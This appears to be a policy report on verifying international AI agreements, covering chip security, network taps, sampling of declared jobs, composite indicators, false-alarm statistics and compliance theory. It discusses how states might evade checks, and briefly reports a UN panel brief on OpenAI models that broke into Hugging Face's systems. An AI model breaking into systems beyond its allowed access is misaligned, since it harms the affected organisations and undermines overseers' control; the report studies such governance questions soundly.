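4. Does the country have data centres that it did not declare?

A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever the checks were weakest. If inspectors caught 95% of false declarations but found only 20% of hidden data centres, the government would build a hidden data centre, and its chance of being caught would be about 20%.

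Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could eventually address all four questions. The layers overlap so that inspectors still have others to rely on if one fails.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that a chip runs | A training run that differs from the declared one | Some features exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
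| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Early pilots; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | More computing than the declared jobs explain | Unsolved technical problems; needs new sensors and secure computers |
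| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Any violation that employees know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' answers to inspectors | Any violation that makes their accounts conflict | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Secret sources, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Already in use |

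Chips could provide the most direct evidence. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a record of each job. Inspectors might use the record to confirm, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. But they would have to trust a chip that a rival may have designed, made or opened up. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which lone researchers with small budgets broke leading companies' security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair such a flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

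Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because they are separate devices, which engineers can keep simple enough for both countries to examine. Suppose a company declares that one of its data centres spent March answering customers' questions. If that work should have taken 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the meter shows 40, a quarter of the electricity is unexplained. For declared training, inspectors could re-run a few randomly chosen stretches on a secure computer and check whether they get roughly the same results. But outside measurements are imprecise, so a forbidden job small enough to fall within the margin of error could go undetected.

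The last three layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 94% (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷). A government could cut that chance to 18% by confining the work to 20 carefully chosen people. The real figures could be lower, because people who work under surveillance don't decide independently. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know about it.

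They judged in July 2025 that a government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. There has been some progress since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. It does not cover how to find undeclared chips.

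Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on one rack of servers, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted its own racks with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes its negative findings too. Both companies have an interest in presenting the field as promising, and a rack holds far fewer than 32,000 chips. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people working on such technology as a small group of engineers.

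### What existing hardware allows

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard. They assume that developers can split training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. The table gives their findings for six kinds of agreement.

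| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
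| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

The agreements that states could verify today mostly concern things they hand over or build together. Limits on training need something new, but some of the parts already exist. Several leading chips offer "confidential computing", the kind of protected area that OpenMined used for its small private tests. Harack and colleagues describe how rivals might use it:

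1. As a chip runs a job, it produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, from the job's code and data. The string reveals nothing about them, but nobody can later swap in different code or data without the string ceasing to match.
2. The country under inspection sends the encrypted code and data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
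3. A program that both countries have reviewed checks that the code and data match the string.
4. The program then runs the inspecting country's secret tests, and only the result, such as "complies", leaves the building.

New network equipment could produce the strings instead, so inspectors would not have to rely on the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install this equipment in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. They expect the complete system to take a few years. The UN board warns that some governments could probably still steal secrets protected by confidential computing.

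Experts the UN board heard from disagreed widely about whether verification hardware is feasible, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the main international proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist "at governance grade", including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that training followed the rules.

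Agreement among the more hopeful papers is also weaker support than it looks, because some of the same people contributed to them. Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for four levels of company audit, co-wrote both the RAND and the Oxford papers. Brundage, Baker, Harack and Trager took part in the discussion that informed the UN brief.

The newest contribution is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and European researchers. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The measures in the earlier plans fit these categories fairly well. Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers are forms of oversight, cryptographic commitments and re-runs can supply proof, and monitored chips and data centres are infrastructure.

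Oversight could start soonest, but it requires letting people into sensitive places. Proof could reveal the least about a company's secrets, but it is only as reliable as the hardware and code that produce it. Monitored infrastructure shows how much computing took place, but little about whether the resulting model is safe.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. They also consider how the two countries could trust the research itself. If American engineers designed a tap alone, Chinese officials would reasonably suspect that it was also being used to spy on them.

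### How many jobs would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could not re-run every computing job a country declares, so they would check a random sample. The formula from nuclear inspections, n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), gives the number of jobs they need to check (n), where N is the number of jobs declared, d is the number used by a forbidden training run, and β is the chance of missing all of those forbidden jobs. If a country declares 10,000 jobs and the inspectors want a 95% chance of picking at least one forbidden job, N is 10,000 and β is 0.05.

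| Forbidden jobs among 10,000 | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 296 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

With 100 forbidden jobs, inspectors need to check only about 3% of the list. With ten, they need to check 26%, so a cheat would seem to do better by packing the run into a few large jobs. Inspectors can counter this by drawing chip-hours at random and checking the job that used each one, which makes large jobs more likely to be picked. If the forbidden run took 1% of all chip-hours, 299 draws would give a 95% chance of hitting it, however the cheat divided it up. Harack and colleagues point out that random checks of small jobs would also be enough to catch a major run split into a thousand parts.

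One assumption behind these numbers is that inspectors always recognise a forbidden job when they check it. If they recognise it only half the time, and each check is independent, they need 591 checks instead of 296. If the same disguise works every time, no number of checks is enough.

Inspectors could also mistake a permitted job for a forbidden one. With a false alarm rate of 1% per job, 296 checks of a fully compliant country would produce about three false alarms, with a 95% chance of at least one. Inspectors would therefore need to test suspicious jobs more closely before accusing anyone.

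The other assumption is that every job is on the list. If the forbidden run took place in a data centre the country never declared, inspectors could check all 10,000 jobs and have no chance of finding it.

### What inspectors might learn by accident

A country that shows its rival more can prove compliance more easily, but it also gives the rival more information that it could use in an attack or a race. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security system that protected his regime.

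Model weights are sensitive because a rival that copied them would gain much of what the developer had paid for. Even a list of addresses that inspectors could use to check that chips are where they should be can be sensitive, because a military planner could use it to choose targets.

The trade-off is worse for some checks than for others. An engineer who walks through a data centre may notice the cooling design, the brand of the network equipment and the names on the doors. A program that reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing else. Declaring a data centre's address reveals little if a rival's spies already know where it is. For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest research into housing data centres in sealed, monitored containers, which a country could move to secret locations after the inspection.

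The tests create a similar conflict. The country being inspected will want to read them to check that they don't extract secrets, but inspectors need to keep them private. A limit on how much information can leave the secure computer would let inspectors keep the tests private.

A system that records what runs on AI chips could also help a government watch its own citizens or companies. Baker and colleagues want to limit this risk by applying verification only at the scale of thousands of chips or more, and by requiring several parties to approve any action that would shut down chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that published research on verification could help people evade it.

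### Showing that something is not there

A country can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating the model, but to prove that it has none, it would have to account for every place where one could be.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a warning for AI from the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. The Americans wanted about seven on-site inspections a year to check that suspicious tremors were not secret tests, and the Soviets would accept at most three. The treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

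Compute makes the task more manageable because the number of chips is finite. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors have confirmed what 980,000 of them are doing. Any hidden work must run on the other 20,000, unless the country also has chips the inspectors don't know about. This limit is useful but loose, because 20,000 chips could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under five months. To rule out a run of that size within a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips.

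### Within reach and out of reach

Given enough cooperation, states could verify some AI commitments fairly well, while others would remain almost untouched.

| Commitment | How far could checks reach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI chips at declared sites | Fairly far | Inspectors can count chips, though older stock is hard to trace |
| Keep training runs below a compute limit | Fairly far for large runs | Chip-hours and power use have to add up |
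| Test each model before wide release | Partly | Inspectors can confirm which test ran on which model |
| Use safety tests that would reveal the danger | Barely | Experts do not yet know how to judge this reliably |
| Limit the military use of AI | Barely | Weapons move around, and armies guard how they work |

The first two rows concern quantities, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why so many proposals start with them. An ideal agreement might allow only models that international experts had approved as safe, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to specify such an agreement, so the paper uses a limit on training compute as a stand-in. A country could stay under that limit and still build something dangerous.

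As with company audits, inspectors could confirm a test's score, but not whether the test would have caught a dangerous ability. According to the UN board, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove much to anyone else.

Military use of AI is even harder to verify. Trump and Xi agreed in November that people should take part in military decisions by AI, but monitoring data centres would provide almost no evidence of whether either country complies. A drone may carry its own small computer, and examining the chip would not show how far an officer was involved in a decision.

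### What the sceptics doubt

Many sceptics point to efficiency gains. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 4,000 in three years, and faster chips would reduce the number further. A fixed compute limit would then permit more dangerous models each year, while a falling limit would require inspectors to monitor smaller and smaller data centres.

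Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could permanently stop a given AI ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If these preparations took longer than expected, governments could also restrict chip production, at considerable cost.

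*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that if countries stop training larger models but keep buying chips, a secret project can reach the old frontier faster each month, which leaves rivals less time to respond. In Gan's calculations, safety research that both countries match and verify would extend the agreement's life to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about 32. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point is a good reason to give a pause a review date and to limit the growth of computing power while it lasts.

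Other sceptics expect cheats to use many small sites. If a developer spread 32,000 chips over 100 buildings, each would hold 320 chips and draw about 450 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large office block. Analysts would struggle to find such buildings in satellite images.

The best reply is to track the chips rather than search for the buildings. Baker and colleagues propose random checks on where chips are and who owns them, from the factory until they are destroyed. A chip missing from its declared site would itself be evidence, even if inspectors never found it. Production is fairly easy to monitor because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Tracking would work much less well for the millions of chips that companies have already sold. A country with its own chip industry might also make some in secret, though Harack and colleagues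 note that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones.

Washington and Beijing would probably not let each other's inspectors near their best models today, and engineers cannot solve this political problem alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer and the two exchange selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. A country can try out a testing method it receives from a rival, so this kind of help requires little verification.

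But parallel work would not show either government whether the other was holding back. IFP therefore wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before an agreement needs them. Harack and colleagues also recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could one day visit the centres without seeing that equipment. A government could do this without any agreement.

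## When do indicators justify a finding of non-compliance?

Inspectors may have chip counts, power readings and test results for one company, some of which suggest compliance while others do not. To find the company non-compliant, someone with the authority to announce that conclusion has to combine the evidence into one judgement and allow for errors in it.

### An index, a dashboard or a minimum

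An index, or composite indicator, combines several indicators into one number. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre. An index is easier for the public to read than a long list of results, and journalists are more likely to report it. But it can hide a serious failure in one area, and its makers can choose a formula that produces the ranking they want. A dashboard avoids this by showing each indicator separately and leaving readers to weigh them. A minimum rule requires a party to reach a set level on every indicator, so that a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

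Anyone building an index must decide how much each indicator counts. The handbook calls these weights "essentially value judgements" and adds that weighting every indicator equally is a judgement too. The table shows scores out of 100 for three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 95 | 65 | 40 |
| Testing before release | 60 | 65 | 70 |
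| Security against theft | 30 | 65 | 90 |
| Index weighted 50/30/20 | **71.5** | 65 | 59 |
| Index weighted 20/30/50 | 52 | 65 | **74** |
| Minimum of 50 on everything | Fails on security | **Passes** | Fails on reporting |

The first set of weights, which suits someone who cares most about openness, gives Alder 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 71.5 and puts Cedar last. The second set puts more weight on security and reverses the order, although no company has changed its behaviour. Birch leads neither index but is the only company to pass the minimum rule. The choice of minimum is also a value judgement, since Cedar would pass too if the minimum were lowered to 40.

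Real rankings can be just as unstable. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on a United Nations index of technology using five weighting methods. South Korea comes fifth when all indicators count equally and second when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs. Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. Finland comes first, or joint first, under all five methods, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of weights. The handbook recommends testing every index this way and publishing the range of ranks.

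The handbook's "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. A company that still scored badly under this method would have little reason to object to the formula. Without limits on the weights, though, Alder could put all the weight on reporting and score 95.

An ordinary average also lets strengths offset weaknesses. In an example from the handbook, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same average as one that scores 6 on all of them. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, reduces this offsetting but does not remove it. It gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6.

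Keeping one commitment does not make up for breaking another. A company that releases an untested model has broken its commitment to test, however well it protects its servers. A finding of non-compliance must therefore concern a specific commitment. Alder's index score of 52 is not a breach, because Alder never committed to a score. An index can only help to show which companies deserve a closer look.

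Dashboards suit this approach better, but readers tend to add up the results in their heads. The handbook describes 21 indicators that rank four countries. A reader who counted only first places would rank one country best because it comes first on eight indicators, more than any other country, even though it comes last on the other thirteen.

Related indicators can also make one fact count twice. In one European index, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88. If a dashboard has one light for publishing a safety framework and another for publishing risk thresholds, a company with no framework would get two red lights for a single omission.

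### False alarms

A minimum rule, under which a single flag is enough for a finding of non-compliance, becomes more likely to produce false findings as the number of indicators grows. If each of ten independent indicators wrongly flags 10% of complying parties, a complying party has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one flag.

A single flag is weaker evidence of a breach than it looks. Suppose 5% of parties are in breach, and an indicator flags 80% of them and 10% of compliant parties. The table shows the results for 1,000 such parties, assuming that each further indicator has the same error rates and errs independently of the others.

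| | In breach | Complying | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by one indicator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged by two | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Flagged by three | 25.6 | 0.95 | 96% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule, where b is the share of parties in breach, s is the share of breaches that the indicator flags, and f is its false alarm rate:

P(breach | flag) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

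With these numbers, it gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. Most flags are false because complying parties outnumber the others by 19 to 1. If one of twenty companies were in breach, the indicator would on average flag about two compliant companies, and would miss the one in breach a fifth of the time.

Requiring a second flag makes an accusation much safer, but 18 of the 50 parties in breach then escape instead of 10.

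The result also depends heavily on how common breaches are. If half of all parties were in breach, a single flag would be right 89% of the time. For most AI commitments, nobody knows the true share or has measured how often the indicators are wrong. Measuring that error rate would require thorough audits of some companies the indicators flagged and some they did not.

The weakest assumption is that the indicators err independently. Suppose one indicator compares a company's test dates with its release dates, another counts models released without a risk assessment, and both use the company's own yearly report. If an employee left one model's row blank, both would flag the company even if it had kept all its commitments. If the second indicator repeated half of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct flags, 36 parties in breach and 47.5 complying parties would have two flags. The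 chance that a party with two flags was in breach would then be 43%, rather than the 77% expected if the indicators erred independently. If the second indicator always agreed with the first, the chance would stay at 30%, the same as with one flag.

When two indicators rely on the same company report, the company can also hide a breach by lying in that report, because it would then pass both checks. A cloud provider's records or an outside test would be a better second indicator, since a mistake in the company's report would not affect them.

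The certainty a finding needs depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose wrongly naming a company is three times as harmful as missing a breach. If the probability of a breach is p, the expected harm is 3(1 − p) from naming the company and p from staying silent. Naming the company does less harm only if p is above 75%, and two independent flags barely raise it that high.

Tests of dangerous abilities are especially prone to false alarms. Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that a model that passes such a test is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For instance, answering biology questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through building a weapon. Righetti suggests first identifying evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and then designing tests to match it.

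Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed an international limit on training compute, would instead make developers show that their models are safe. Under that rule, a company that could not explain a flag would be found non-compliant. This would expose more breaches, but it would also make careful companies stop safe work more often. An agreement should specify who has to prove what, because the tests are so uncertain that the burden of proof will often decide the case.

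Verifiers can sometimes establish non-compliance without estimating its probability, for example when a company promised to publish a document by a certain date and did not.

### What does high compliance show?

Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about what it means when reliable findings show that nearly everyone is complying.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally intend to keep their treaties. They call this an assumption because nobody can test it by counting. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no statistical way to weigh the invasions against the borders it respected.

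In their view, governments seldom break treaties deliberately, and apparent breaches usually have one of three causes:

- The text is ambiguous.
- The government lacks the money, staff or expertise to comply.
- Change takes time, so a check in the early years makes compliance look worse than it will turn out to be.

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, provides an example of the second cause. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

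Chayes and Chayes also give an example of ambiguity that resembles AI safety frameworks. While the Reagan administration was developing missile defences, a special legal unit in the US Defense Department checked each planned test against detailed internal rules to ensure that it complied with a treaty with the Soviet Union. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviets. Outsiders have as little reason to accept an AI company's judgement of its own models against unpublished criteria, even though the company may be just as sincere.

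In "On Compliance", Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes conclude that a treaty needs an "acceptable" level of compliance rather than perfect compliance. American police, for example, tolerate average speeds about ten miles per hour above the limit on interstate highways. The acceptable level is stricter where other parties have more to lose, as in treaties on nuclear weapons.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is high, but argue that this is because governments tend to choose treaties they can keep without much effort. They compare this to a school district whose orchestras rehearse 75% less than those in neighbouring districts but make no more mistakes. A school board member who counts the mistakes decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that her district's orchestras may be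 playing easier pieces.

"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" argues that the important measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes parties depart from what they would have done anyway. Analysts can estimate what parties would have done from their conduct at signing or from the earlier trend. Suppose a developer tests each model for two weeks and promises to test for three. The depth is one week, or less if the developer's testing periods were already getting longer.

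By this measure, several famous treaties were shallow. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging emissions before they ratified the Montreal Protocol.

Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge 100% tariffs. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation would not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

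They also doubt that most breaches are innocent. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s demanded a lot, and its members broke it repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and vague treaty wording can't explain a false announcement about a ship's size. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons although the limit was 33,000.

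The argument about selection is convincing, so a high compliance rate alone is weak evidence of either the parties' honesty or the treaty's value. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that whaling countries kept to their quotas while whale numbers collapsed, because the quotas were too high. The case for punishment is less certain. Downs and colleagues point out that enforcement grew stronger as trade agreements became deeper, but governments that wanted deep agreements may also have wanted strong enforcement. They also concede that some arms treaties around the end of the Cold War made large cuts without enforcement provisions, though the collapse of the Soviet system makes those cases hard to interpret.

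For AI commitments, a few extra indicators could help to distinguish the explanations.

| What to measure | Ambiguity or lack of capacity | A promise that asks for little | Deliberate breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct before the promise | Well short of it | Already close to it | Well short of it |
| Who fails | Small or new companies, or those in disputed cases | Almost nobody | Those that gain most from failing |
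| When they fail | At first, then less each year | Rarely | When complying becomes expensive |
| Effect of help or clearer wording | Failures fall | Little change | Failures continue |
| Openness | The company reports the problem | There is little to report | Records are missing or false |

The depth of a promise can differ between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul promise to publish one required nothing new of them. It required more of companies without a framework, but only a document, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation when large, well-funded companies fail to publish one.

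The promise not to release a model above a risk threshold could demand much more of companies. A useful indicator would be how many releases each company delayed or cancelled because of its thresholds. If no company ever did so, every model might have been safe, or the thresholds might be too lax to matter. The count would include costly decisions like OpenAI's restriction of its Astra models in August 2026.

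### Who could make the finding?

A statistical body could calculate the indicators the same way for every party, but statistics can't settle whether a company's excuse is good enough. A panel of experts could judge the technical evidence if companies had to show it to them. A political board has more authority, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, but its members may protect their allies. Outside scorers can publish freely, but they see little beyond public documents.

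No international body currently has the job of deciding whether AI safety commitments are being kept. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI seems the most obvious candidate, but it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", Lennon and Mohamed write in *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. It publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

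The panel can still examine what a particular company did. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN Scientific Panel on AI, presents the panel's first thematic brief, on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities. A finding of non-compliance would also have required comparing OpenAI's conduct with its promises, which is outside the panel's mandate.

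Some researchers doubt that the panel has shown enough independence even for its present work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel has left open how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Naming companies or governments in breach would make that question more pressing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the general difficulty that scientists need freedom from politics to be credible, while governments need assessments that take political realities into account.

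The international network of government AI institutes, which began work in November 2024, is a forum where members do joint research and develop common testing methods. It has no power to rule on compliance, and its members could not easily give it that power. The American institute, now called CAISI, does not control the release of models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the US-China dialogue. Australia's institute is an advisory body with no explicit mandate for verification, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

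The Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap" because, in both the United States and China, the people who know how to test models often lack the power to act on the results. These experts can also face political pressure. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

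The OECD collects companies' voluntary reports on the Hiroshima code but does not rule on whether they comply with it. It also runs a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, partly with information that governments supply. In May 2026, for example, a national contact point added the entry *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which an OECD analyst later updated. The OECD has the statistical skills to build indicators, and it still follows the handbook's steps for its own indices, with expert groups advising on the weights. But judging the compliance of its own members and their largest companies would be a very different role.

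One solution would be for experts to decide whether a party had broken its commitment and publish their reasons, and for a political board to decide what to do about it. The board should not be able to suppress the experts' finding. Under the old world trade rules, either side in a dispute could veto the judges' report. Under the World Trade Organization, a report takes effect unless every member rejects it, as Downs and colleagues describe. But from 2019 the organisation no longer had enough appeal judges, so a losing government could stall a case by appealing.

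The experts' nationality would matter too. The Lowy Institute argues that a country with frontier developers might be lenient with its own companies or use inspections to spy on their rivals. It suggests that Australia, which has no such companies, could help run the checks, though it concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral.

### Help or punishment?

The two accounts of compliance lead to different responses. If a party did not understand its duty or could not carry it out, Chayes and Chayes would have the other parties explain the rules and provide money or technical help. For an AI start-up, this could mean a published ruling on which models need testing and free use of a shared testing team. Such help would not stop a rich company from skipping a test to beat a rival to market.

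Downs and colleagues argue that the punishment for a deliberate breach must at least offset the violator's gain. Suppose a company earns an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, and the chance of detecting and proving the breach is 50%. A fine would have to exceed $100 million ($50 million / 0.5) to make cheating unprofitable. The maximum fine under the Illinois law is $3 million, even for repeated violations. Losing customers or access to rented chips might cost a company far more.

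In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance, and Sustainable Development*, Zaelke and Higdon (2021) think compliance improves most when governments appeal both to a party's interests and to its sense of what is appropriate. Companies have a reason to hide problems if governments only punish, and a reason to claim they are unable to comply if governments only offer help.

The response should also depend on the strength of the evidence. In the example with 1,000 parties, fining everyone with a single flag would punish 95 complying parties and only 40 in breach. Asking all 135 for an explanation would take the complying parties a few days' work. Two independent flags could trigger an inspection, and a public finding should be made only on the basis of the inspection's results and the party's reply. A company that misread an unclear rule could then get a deadline to correct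 the problem, while one that falsified its records could face a fine at once.
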